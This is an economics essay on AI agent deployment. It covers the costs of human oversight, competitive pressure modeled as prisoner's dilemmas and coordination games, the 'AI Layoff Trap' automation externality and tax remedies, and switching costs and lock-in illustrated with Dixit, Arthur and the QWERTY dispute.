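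*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to every payment rule based only on accuracy. With simple bonuses, the required payment grows in proportion to $1/p$, as in the example. Under more elaborate rules it still grows without limit, but the minimum that Yin and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. When the error rate falls from 12% to 0.1%, $1/p$ rises 120-fold but its logarithm rises only about threefold. How quickly oversight becomes unaffordable may therefore depend a lot on how firms pay for it. Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative. A $133 fine for each missed error would motivate the clerk just as well and cost a careful clerk only about $0.33 per request on average, but few people would take a job on those terms.

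Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It can limit or delay its use of AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. A firm that chooses the second option knowingly runs an agent that sometimes fails, for reasons unrelated to its rivals. On the third option, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues with a similar result, in which an organization may hold back investment in reliability so that its workers keep gathering information themselves.

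Yin and colleagues propose solving this problem by planting errors. If the shop puts a known error into 5% of the cases it sends to the clerk, and pays $26.67 for each one caught, the expected reward for checking is $1 per case however good the agent is. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or the clerk will look only for them. Yin and colleagues tested the idea on real survey and protein data, but with simulated workers who responded to pay exactly as assumed in the model.

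Money also can't fix a reviewer's mistaken beliefs. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overestimate an AI system put in too little effort, and over some range a more capable system makes the combined result worse. Underestimating the system can be a problem too. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those with an AI tool did about as well, on average, as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for how often those predictions were based on the same information they had.

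A company might do better to have people check fewer cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's predictions on those remaining cases added almost no benefit. This policy depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which the Princeton tests give some reason to doubt.

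### Deploying at a loss in order to learn

A firm can have a good reason to deploy an agent that currently loses money. Suppose each error costs $100 and the shop bears the whole loss. The agent costs $12.50 per request against the clerk's $8.00, so a trial on 1,000 live requests loses $4,500. But the shop expects next year's model to get only 4% of requests wrong. That agent would cost $4.50 per request and save $35,000 a month on 10,000 requests. The trial would be worth the money if it had even a 13% chance of letting the shop start using the better model a month earlier.

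What the shop learns has to outlast the current model. It might learn that its refund policy contradicts itself, or that a person needs to look at photos of damage. Those lessons will still be useful next year, but instructions tuned to one model's quirks may not be.

Rapid progress is also a reason to wait. If next year's model works well from the first day, a shop that waits gets the same agent without paying for the trial. Early deployment makes sense only if the shop's own preparation, and not just the quality of the model, limits how well the agent works. It also has to be the cheapest way to learn. The shop could run the agent on old requests for $0.50 each, without risk to any customer, and use live requests only for what it can't learn from the old ones. The trial should also be small. Running the agent on all 120,000 requests in a year would lose $540,000, and the shop would probably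 learn very little from the last 100,000.

Some firms won't learn much even from a live deployment. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't try the alternatives. They also cite a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The developers had expected to be more than 20% faster, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but a firm that relies on its staff's impressions could still make the same kind of mistake.

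The reasoning also fails if customers bear the losses, because the firm is then the one that benefits from the lessons. It fails too if the firm can't stop using the agent when the results are bad.

Some firms seem to be taking a long view. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026) found that 14 of 20 wholesale firms (70%) expected to wait five years or more for meaningful returns on their AI investments, though their answers cover AI in general rather than agents. This patience is consistent with investing in AI to gain experience, but a firm that didn't want to admit a bad investment might give the same answer.

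### Where firms limit their agents

If firms weigh errors by what they cost, they should give agents more freedom where mistakes cost little and less where they cost a lot. In the same survey, 60 senior technology executives said how much authority they would grant an agent today. They worked at US goods companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, with 20 each from wholesale, retail, and construction and manufacturing. Fifty-five would let an agent retrieve information but not act on it. Four would allow no access, and one would let an agent take some actions with human approval.

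On average, these companies still used AI for between 31 and 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes the limit as a governance decision rather than a judgment about what agents can do. In an earlier PYMNTS Intelligence survey (2025), 98% of leaders were similarly unwilling to let agents take actions in core systems.

The survey is good evidence that large firms can limit what they let agents do, which counts against the idea that competition forces them to hand over everything. It is weaker evidence that firms weigh the risks of each task. A firm that did so might let an agent pay $10 refunds but not $1,000 ones, whereas allowing agents only to look up information seems like a blanket rule. The sample is also small, and Bain's larger survey found many companies that let agents act within set limits.

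Visa's *2026 global digital shopping index agentic edition* (2026) comes closer to showing that companies limit AI according to risk. Merchants in the survey were open to letting AI place orders under fixed rules, but not to giving it control over pricing or fraud liability. Mistakes in either area would cost the merchants themselves money, so their caution doesn't show that they would be as careful with losses that fall on customers.

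Restricting an agent to look-up access doesn't prevent such losses either. Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt just by answering a question. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that in April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, told a developer about a nonexistent new limit of one device per subscription. If an agent's answers go to an employee instead of a customer, the employee has to catch the mistakes, and has less reason to look for them as the agent improves.

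## Competitive pressure to deploy

The second premise of the lock-in argument is that firms deploy agents that often fail because they could lose customers to competitors, and not just for the expected profit. For example, an agent that costs more than clerks once its mistakes are counted is a bad investment for a shop with no competitors, but the shop might still deploy it if a competitor could take its customers. "Competitive pressure" can mean several things, however, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

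### Deploying whatever the rival does

Two online shops each earn $100,000 a month and handle refunds with clerks. An agent would cost either shop $10,000 a month more than its clerks, counting wrong refunds, but it answers customers at 3 a.m. If only one shop offers that, it takes business worth $30,000 a month from the other. If both do, neither gains business and each is $10,000 a month worse off. The table shows monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with shop A's first.

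| | B keeps clerks | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps clerks | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| A deploys | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

If B keeps its clerks, A earns $120,000 by deploying and $100,000 by keeping its own. If B deploys, A earns $90,000 by deploying and $70,000 by keeping its clerks. Deploying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it pays best whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma because B faces the same choice, so both shops deploy and each earns $90,000 instead of the $100,000 it would earn if both kept their clerks.

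A dominant strategy isn't always a trap. If the agent saved each shop $10,000 a month, deploying would still be dominant, but each shop would end up with $110,000. To identify a trap, it is more useful to ask what a single owner of both shops would do than whether one shop would deploy if its rival didn't. The shop would deploy whether the agent saved or lost money, but the single owner would deploy it only if it saved money.

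The shops could promise each other to keep their clerks, but each would earn $20,000 more by breaking the promise. They need a rule that someone enforces, which they can't easily write themselves because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A regulator would have some reason to suspect the shops too, since their customers would lose the 3 a.m. service.

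### Deploying only if the rival does

Now suppose the two shops share an outside call center, which costs $40,000 a month in total even if only one of them uses it. Each shop earns $120,000 before paying for refund handling. An AI agent would cost $30,000 a month, including the cost of wrong refunds.

| | B keeps call center | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps call center | 100, 100 | 80, 90 |
| A deploys | 90, 80 | 90, 90 |

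As long as B stays with the call center, A is better off staying too. If B leaves, A has to pay the whole $40,000 and is better off deploying the agent. In this coordination problem, A will leave if it thinks B is more likely than not to leave, so a rumor alone could make both shops switch to an agent that neither wanted.

A simple promise works here because neither shop gains by breaking it. But the shops have to make it early, since it won't reopen a call center that has already closed.

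### Copying other firms

A company may also deploy an agent because it takes other companies' choices as evidence that the agent works. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this kind of inference can mislead a whole industry, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose shops decide one after another whether to deploy an agent that has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each shop runs a test that is right two times in three, and it can see what earlier shops chose but not their test results. The first shop follows its own test. If the first shop deployed and the second shop's test goes badly, the two results cancel out and the second shop tosses a coin. If both deploy, the third shop deploys even if its own test went badly, because the two earlier choices outweigh one bad result. Every later shop is in the same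 position, so they all deploy whatever their own tests show.

This is an information cascade, in which a hundred shops could deploy the agent on the basis of one favorable test and a coin toss. If the agent isn't worthwhile, the first two shops will both deploy it 22% of the time. Cascades that start later raise the chance that the industry adopts it to 29%.

In this example, the shops need each other's test results rather than an agreement to hold back, because no shop loses anything when another deploys. Requiring firms to publish their agents' error rates would help, and even one large, credible public test could end a cascade.

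Copying rivals can also protect managers from blame. If a shop's agent fails and its rivals all bought the same one, the manager can say that nobody predicted the failure. A manager who kept the clerks while rivals' agents succeeded has no such excuse. Publishing error rates does less to discourage this kind of copying, because the manager wants protection from blame more than information.

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), Ganz applies the economist James Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment" to AI. A firm may think a technology is overhyped and still spend heavily on it, because it fears what will happen if its competitors do so first. Even when that fear is real, it can be hard to tell which of two situations the firm is in. It may want to invest even if its rivals hold back, in order to get ahead of them, in which case only an enforced rule will stop it. Or it may prefer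 to hold back if they do, and then a credible promise could be enough.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a less obvious way that competition can cause too much automation. Workers who lose their jobs spend less. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but its rivals bear most of the lost spending, which is an externality.

In the model, $N$ identical firms share their industry's revenue equally. Each automated task saves a firm $s$, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by $\ell$, of which the firm itself bears only $\ell/N$. Automation gets harder as it proceeds. Once a firm has automated a share $\alpha$ of its tasks, the next one costs an extra $k\alpha$ to integrate. The firm stops when that extra cost uses up the gain:

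$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

If the firms decided together to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss:

$$\alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

Suppose a task costs $1 in wages or $0.30 with AI, so automating it saves $0.70. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, leaving them $0.70 short. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $0.35 in sales. With $k$ set at $1, a monopolist or firms deciding jointly would automate 35% of tasks, but competing firms would automate more.

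| | Share of tasks automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 0¢ | 100¢ |
| Joint optimum | 35% | 6.1¢ | 75.5¢ |
| Two firms | 52.5% | 4.6¢ | 63.3¢ |
| Ten firms | 66.5% | 1.2¢ | 53.5¢ |
| Very many firms | 70% | 0¢ | 51¢ |

The last two columns average over all tasks, automated or not. With very many firms, owners gain nothing from AI and workers lose almost half their income. Both groups would be better off at 35%.

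Owners can end up worse off than before AI. Suppose integration costs nothing and AI saves only $0.20 per task, while each automated task still costs the industry $0.35 in sales. With ten firms, each bears $0.035 of that loss, so a firm gains $0.165 on each task it automates. All ten therefore automate everything, and each loses $0.15 per task.

Firms in the basic model aren't trying to keep up with each other, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race. A firm with nine rivals automates 66.5% of its tasks whether those rivals automate everything or nothing, because their automation doesn't appear in the formula for its best choice. Competition matters only because rivals absorb most of the damage from a firm's automation.

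### Why a tax closes the gap

With ten firms, each firm automates 31.5 percentage points more of its tasks than is jointly optimal, because it ignores $0.315 of the $0.35 in sales lost per automated task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount the firm ignores, $\ell(1 - 1/N)$. The firm then gains $0.70 − $0.035 − $0.315 = $0.35 from automating a task, before integration costs, and stops at the joint optimum of 35%.

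They compare this tax with five other policies. A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates one more task, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the most profitable choice before a 20% tax is still the most profitable after it.

Retraining helps by reducing lost spending. If laid-off workers recovered 65% of their wages instead of 30%, the gap would halve to about 16 points. It would close completely only if they recovered all of their wages. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

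Giving workers a share of profits also returns some spending to the industry, but not much. Even if ten firms gave workers all their profits, they would still automate 63.6% of tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because each dollar it gave up would bring in only a few cents in extra sales.

Agreements between firms to limit automation fail for the same reason as the promise to keep clerks. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximize their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% of tasks while the others stayed at 66.5%. Each of the five could then earn more by automating further, and the other four would struggle to check whether it had.

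The conclusion that only a tax works applies only to these six policies. In the same equations, paying firms $0.315 for each task they leave to a person would work equally well, as would a legal limit of 35% on automation. To work, a policy has to change what a firm gains from automating one more task or take away the choice.

US tax policy currently favors automation over labor. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective tax rate is 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. This incentive doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist would also save tax by automating.

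### Replies and rival policies

Scott Santens, an advocate of basic income, objects to the result about the policy in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He accepts that the trap exists but argues that the model defines basic income as something that can't affect behavior. In practice, he writes, people with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain or wait for a better job, so they would recover more of their lost wages, and the model implies that this narrows the gap.

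That is a fair criticism of the main result, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do warn against applying it to every kind of basic income. But Santens needs evidence that laid-off workers would move into better-paid work. He cites a study of Alaska's annual payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment. That suggests the payment doesn't stop people working, but it provides little evidence about how laid-off workers fare.

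Two other replies argue for more than a tax. Ganz reads the model as restating Karl Marx's argument about competition and favors some collective control over investment. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) also opposes letting firms alone set the pace of automation.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) poses a bigger challenge to the tax, though it starts with the same externality. In its model, automation moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it, and the economy can fall into a slump. But a central bank that keeps everyone employed can turn the slump into a boom. This may raise inflation at first, and later the bank may be unable to cut interest rates because they are already at zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend adding employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes. They don't consider a slump the most likely outcome.

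Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that lower interest rates could in principle replace the lost demand, but argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are permanent. The two papers therefore disagree more about how well ordinary economic policy can cope with the externality than about the externality itself.

### Does the model apply to agents that fail?

The basic model assumes that AI does each task as well as a person. If correcting mistakes costs a firm $0.20 per automated task, the saving falls from $0.70 to $0.50. The joint optimum then drops to 15%, while ten competing firms automate 46.5%. Errors reduce automation in both cases, but the gap is still 31.5 percentage points.

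The result changes if errors reduce what a firm has to sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to AI that produces more than a person does. Each firm then automates further to take market share from the others, but none gains any because they all do it. Better AI therefore widens the gap. If AI produces less than a person, the same equations imply that a firm loses market share by automating more, so competition holds it back. The model can therefore explain why firms would race to replace people with AI that works, but not why they would race to deploy agents that often fail.

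The size of the gap also depends on how broadly one defines the industry. Laid-off refund clerks might spend half their income on mass-market goods, but they would spend much less on kettles. If they spend 1% at kettle shops, each automated task costs those shops only $0.007 in sales, and ten shops exceed their joint optimum by about 0.6 points. The trap therefore involves consumer businesses as a whole, and an agreement among kettle shops would barely affect it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs anywhere reduce spending everywhere. They may be right, but their argument makes the shop's direct competitors less important.

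The effect disappears if laid-off workers quickly find equally good jobs. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), Hendrickson argues that people will still have work even if AI becomes better at everything. In his example, Betty grows both carrots and bananas better than Adam does, but Adam gives up only a quarter of a banana for each carrot he grows, while Betty gives up half, so it still makes sense for Adam to grow carrots. This is a good argument that jobs will exist, but it doesn't show that they will pay as well as the old ones or that people will find them quickly, and the model depends on both. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in earlier waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also accept that AI layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be visible.

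Proof that firms automate too much would not show that competition is the cause. Economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi describe a different cause that would affect even a firm with no rivals. Workers who lose their jobs often can't borrow enough to maintain their spending while they look for new ones, and firms ignore this hardship when they automate. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation to the best speed improves welfare by 4%.

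### What executives report

Surveys of executives are the most direct evidence of pressure, but they are weak evidence of pressure from competitors. WRITER, which sells AI agents, reported in a press release that 64% of chief executives feared being replaced if they failed to lead their companies "through the AI transition". The web page for the same survey, WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), gives 61%. The trade publication CIO Dive also reports 61%, but says the figure is for enterprise technology leaders.

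The survey ran from December 17, 2025, to January 25, 2026, and covered 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees. WRITER calls the polling firm independent in its press release, though Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the survey as work for WRITER. All the executives worked at companies that permit generative AI tools, so the sample excludes companies that resisted the pressure by banning them.

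The difference between 61% and 64% hardly matters. The wording of the statement matters more, because a chief executive can fail to lead a company through the transition by deploying a bad agent or by deploying none. Many would presumably fear for their jobs after failing at any project this large. The statement also doesn't mention competitors.

Other answers in the survey suggest that some companies deploy AI for appearances. Three quarters of executives told WRITER that their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for internal guidance, and 39% had no formal strategy for earning revenue from AI tools. Almost half called AI adoption at their company a massive disappointment, and only 23% saw a significant return from agents. Managers deploying AI to protect themselves from blame would explain these answers at least as well as competition between companies would.

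The sample may be unusual, though. In the same survey, 69% of executives said their company was making layoffs because of AI, whereas only 2.0% of businesses in the Census supplement said AI had reduced their employment. WRITER surveyed only organizations with at least 100 employees, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Pressure from a company's board can discourage deployment as well as encourage it. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026* cites research by the AI software company Dataiku, in which 85% of chief information officers in Britain felt more pressure from their boards than in 2024 to show a material return on AI. A manager under that pressure has a reason to drop an agent that loses money. In the same research, 84% said employees were creating agents and apps faster than the IT department could govern them. Some agents may therefore be in use because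 an employee found them handy, rather than because management was responding to competitors.

Executives' public explanations have similar problems. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount that when the payments company Block cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Dorsey may have meant this, but a chief executive who had hired too many people would also have reason to present the cuts as foresight.

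Asking managers why they automate might not reveal competitive pressure, even if they answer honestly. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm with nine rivals automates almost twice as much as a monopolist would, yet its chief executive could truthfully say that the only aim was to cut costs. Conversely, a manager who says "we would fall behind" may simply be describing a good investment, because a shop that keeps its clerks does fall behind if an agent saves its rivals $10,000 a month.

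### Data that would separate pressure from profit

Studies of older technologies are mixed on whether competition speeds adoption. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that European firms more exposed to competition from Chinese imports adopted more information technology. But Timothy Hannan and John McDowell found in 1984 that US banks installed cash machines sooner in local markets dominated by a few banks.

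Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that competitive pressure accelerates AI adoption. But as they describe the study, firms under scrutiny over labor issues invested in AI automation rather than in other information technology. That scrutiny came from the media, so the study provides little evidence about pressure from rivals.

A better test would compare firms in the same trade that face different numbers of local competitors but pay the same for their agents and lose the same amount from each error. If competition pushes firms into bad deployments, those with more competitors should keep agents with higher error rates. If firms care only about the expected cost of a task, they should all stop using agents at about the same error rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest looking at profits. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so falling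 profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small firms, would support their model.

Two competing shops, A and B, may deploy agents in the same month because a better model has just come out, so timing alone doesn't show that one is reacting to the other. Researchers would need something that affected only one of them, such as a discount that a vendor offered only to B. If A then deployed too, before B had any results to show, A would be reacting to B's decision rather than to the technology. A could still be imitating B rather than fearing the loss of customers. If hotels in the same town also followed B, imitation would be the better explanation, since hotels don't compete with shops for sales.

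The most useful records would be forecasts firms made before deploying an agent, showing what they expected to earn from it if their competitors used one and if their competitors didn't. A shop that expected to lose $10,000 a month on an agent, but deployed it to avoid losing $30,000 in sales to a competitor, would be a clear example of the second premise.

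## Switching costs and lock-in

A shop that deployed a refund agent to keep up with a competitor may later find that the agent costs more than it brings in. Dropping the agent is cheap if the shop only has to cancel a subscription, but not if it has to rebuild its refund department. What a firm must spend or lose to leave a system it already uses is called the switching cost. The third premise of the lock-in argument is that this cost is higher than the cost of adopting the system.

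### What a firm has to rebuild

The shop could change the model behind its agent, move to another vendor's platform, or stop using AI for refunds. The table lists what each change would involve.

| | Change the model | Change the platform | Stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of lock-in | Vendor | Vendor | Technology |
| Prompts | Retest, perhaps rewrite | Retest, perhaps rewrite | Write guidance for people instead |
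| Tests | Run again | Export or rebuild | Replace with checks on clerks' work |
| Tool connections | Mostly keep | Rebuild, unless both platforms use a common standard | Give clerks working screens |
| Permissions | Mostly keep | Issue again | Give to clerks |
| Stored data | Mostly keep | Export and convert | Export in a form clerks can use |
| Contracts | Often keep | End one, sign another | End |
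| Workflows | Keep | Mostly keep | Redesign |
| Staff | Keep | Some retraining | Hire and train |

The hardest thing to predict is how well prompts, the written instructions for the agent, will work on a new model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned to one model lowered other models' accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4%. Results were better with chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where a prompt optimized for one model helped the other in 31 of 49 pairs of models and hurt it in 16. But individual prompts can do much worse than these averages. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts were cut down to the shortest version that still worked. One model's short prompt worked on all five of the other models, while another's worked on none of them.

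So the shop will probably notice little when it changes models, but it can't be sure without testing, which makes a good set of stored tests valuable. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer of the software company 6sense, says in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that such tests turn a model change from "a leap of faith" into a routine check.

A company that never leaves its vendor still has to do much of the work of switching, because model developers retire their old models. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), this forces companies to migrate products built on those models about once every 12 months. The extra cost of leaving a vendor is only what the company spends beyond these routine migrations.

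Connections and permissions depend more on the platform. Common standards, especially the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reduce this dependence by letting different models use the same databases and tools. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that logins and the choice of models still vary between providers, and that whatever an agent has stored in a vendor's memory service is costly to export. Suppliers of business software can also restrict access. According to CIO Dive, the research firm Forrester warned that new rules at SAP, a large supplier, would limit what other companies' agents can do with its software.

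*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI agents will be able to match one system's data fields to another's and test the new connections, which would remove any lock-in that came only from the labor of switching. The shop would still be locked in if it couldn't export its data or if its business partners refused to switch. Agents would help less if the shop wanted to go back to using clerks, because it would still have to find people and rebuild their skills.

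Vendor lock-in also affects how well an agent works. If moving to a better vendor would cost the shop $200,000, the shop will put up with errors that cost it less than that, and a vendor who knows this has less reason to fix them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how switching costs make buyers less able to act on failures they can see.

### Why a firm keeps an agent it would not buy today

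A hypothetical larger retailer plans three years ahead and, for simplicity, treats a dollar in three years as worth a dollar now. Installing a refund agent costs $3 million, and going back to clerks would cost $6 million. The retailer will install the agent only if the gain from it is more than $1 million a year, because a smaller gain wouldn't repay the $3 million in three years. Once the agent is running, the retailer will remove it only if the loss from it is more than $2 million a year, because three years of smaller losses would cost less than going back to clerks.

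If the agent's annual result is between a gain of $1 million and a loss of $2 million, the retailer keeps whatever it already has. For example, a retailer whose agent loses $1.5 million a year will keep it, because staying costs $4.5 million and leaving costs $6 million. An identical retailer that still employs clerks would not install the agent. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

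The retailer keeps the agent because switching would cost another $6 million. Its decision is not based on the $3 million it has already spent, which it can't recover whether it stays or leaves, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy.

The third premise is therefore stronger than the lock-in argument requires. If going back cost only $1.5 million, half as much as entering, the retailer would still keep an agent that lost up to $500,000 a year. It would drop a losing agent immediately only if going back were free.

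How far ahead managers look matters as much as the exit cost. If the retailer looked six years ahead instead of three, it would leave once its losses passed $1 million a year. A manager who expects to change jobs in a year and cares only about results until then would tolerate losses of almost $6 million.

Keeping the agent can also be right for the retailer but wrong once its customers' costs are included. Suppose the agent costs the retailer $1.5 million a year and its customers another $1 million, and going back would cost $6 million. Over three years the agent would cost them $7.5 million in total, so going back would be worthwhile. But the retailer counts only its own $4.5 million, so it keeps the agent.

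### How uncertainty widens the gap

Now suppose the retailer doesn't know how good next year's model will be. After the first year, the agent's annual result is equally likely to be $2.5 million better or worse for the remaining two years. The average result is the same as before, but the retailer can now gain by waiting to find out.

If the agent is losing $2.5 million a year, the retailer can leave now for $6 million or wait a year and lose $2.5 million. If the new model is good, the agent then breaks even and the retailer keeps it. If it is bad, the agent would lose $5 million a year, so the retailer pays $6 million to leave. The expected cost of waiting is $2.5 million plus half of $6 million, or $5.5 million, so the retailer waits. Without the uncertainty it would have left, because three years of losses would have cost $7.5 million.

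The same reasoning applies to a retailer that is thinking about installing an agent and could put off the decision for a year.

| | Installs the agent for a gain above | Removes the agent for a loss above |
|---|---|---|
| Results certain | $1 million a year | $2 million a year |
| Results uncertain | $2 million a year | $2.75 million a year |

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) worked out the general case for a firm whose selling price moves at random. The firm enters at one trigger price and leaves at a much lower one, and the gap is significant even when entering and leaving cost little. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) offered this as an explanation for why real firms stay in business for long periods while losing money.

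According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, whether more uncertainty widens the gap depends on the kind of uncertainty, and well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are persistent. The retailer has good reason to wait if its agent misreads photos and the next model may fix that, but much less if its customers hate dealing with an agent.

Rapid progress in AI therefore gives firms a sensible reason to keep poor agents. But Dixit's theory also predicts that firms will be slow to deploy them, so it can't explain why a firm would rush to deploy an agent it expects to lose money on. That would need another explanation, such as fear of a competitor or the wish to learn early.

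### How early adoption can favor a worse technology

In Dixit's model, a firm decides alone. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a whole economy can get stuck with a technology when each adopter makes it more attractive to the next. The technology can become more attractive because suppliers learn from experience or because more compatible products come onto the market.

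*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, sets out Arthur's numerical example. Half the firms prefer technology A, which is worth 10 to them at the start, while B is worth 8. The other half have the opposite preference. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone. Firms choose one after another in random order, so at first the lead shifts back and forth. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the firms that prefer B do better with A, and nobody chooses B again. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after a little over 400 adoptions, and nobody can predict which.

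Neither technology is better overall in that version. In another version, all firms have the same preferences, and B starts out worse but improves faster.

| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first firm chooses A because 10 is more than 4. That makes A even more attractive to the second firm, and B never gets a customer. A hundred firms get a total value of 1,495 from A, when they could have had 1,885 from B.

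For refunds, the choice might be between agents that work alone and simpler software that helps clerks work faster. Each shop that installs an agent attracts more vendors and consultants to the agent business, which makes agents more attractive to the next shop. If shops kept choosing agents, nobody would develop the software for clerks, even though clerks using a well-developed version might have been cheaper.

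Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who have criticized this theory since 1990, object that somebody usually stands to profit from the better technology. In Puffert's account of their argument, B's owner could sell below cost until enough firms had adopted it, then raise the price. AI vendors seem to do something similar. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that they usually subsidize the use of their tools. A better agent should therefore be able to displace a worse one. But nobody owns the practice of handling refunds by hand. Call-center companies might offer a discount to win the work back, but it is hard to see who else would pay to help a shop go back to using clerks.

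An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), also assumes that each firm keeps the technology it chose. Firms may change AI models every year, so this assumption describes their choice of model poorly. It better describes their use of AI in general, if they replace every model they drop with another.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

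The best-known example of this kind of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to an early typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Later machines didn't have this problem, but by then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David attributed the lock-in to three causes: the machine and the typist's skill had to match, each layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and nobody could recover the effort of learning one.

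David also believed the layout was inferior. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout typed so much faster that retraining them paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. Their popular account, *Typing Errors* (Reason magazine, 1996), describes flaws in a Navy study that compared 14 typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout with 18 given more QWERTY training. The study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. One expert reported that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak layout, had run the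 experiment himself.

Later estimates are smaller but vary. According to Puffert, the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. The Navy's typists spent 83 hours on the Dvorak layout. If Dvorak saved 5% of typing time, someone who typed for two hours a day would save six minutes a day and need 830 working days to make up those hours.

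QWERTY could therefore be slightly worse and still not worth replacing. The two sides were partly answering different questions. David mainly wanted to show that history had determined the layout. Liebowitz and Margolis wanted to know whether the market had failed, and they count an outcome as a failure only if it is worth the cost of fixing. By that standard, the retailer's loss of $1.5 million a year on its agent is not a failure, because removing the agent would cost $6 million.

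A firm's long use of an AI agent is very weak evidence of lock-in, since firms also keep agents that work well. To show lock-in, a researcher would have to compare the agent with clerks in a test not run by a supplier of either, and then estimate the cost of returning to clerks. Few published comparisons of agents and people come close to this.

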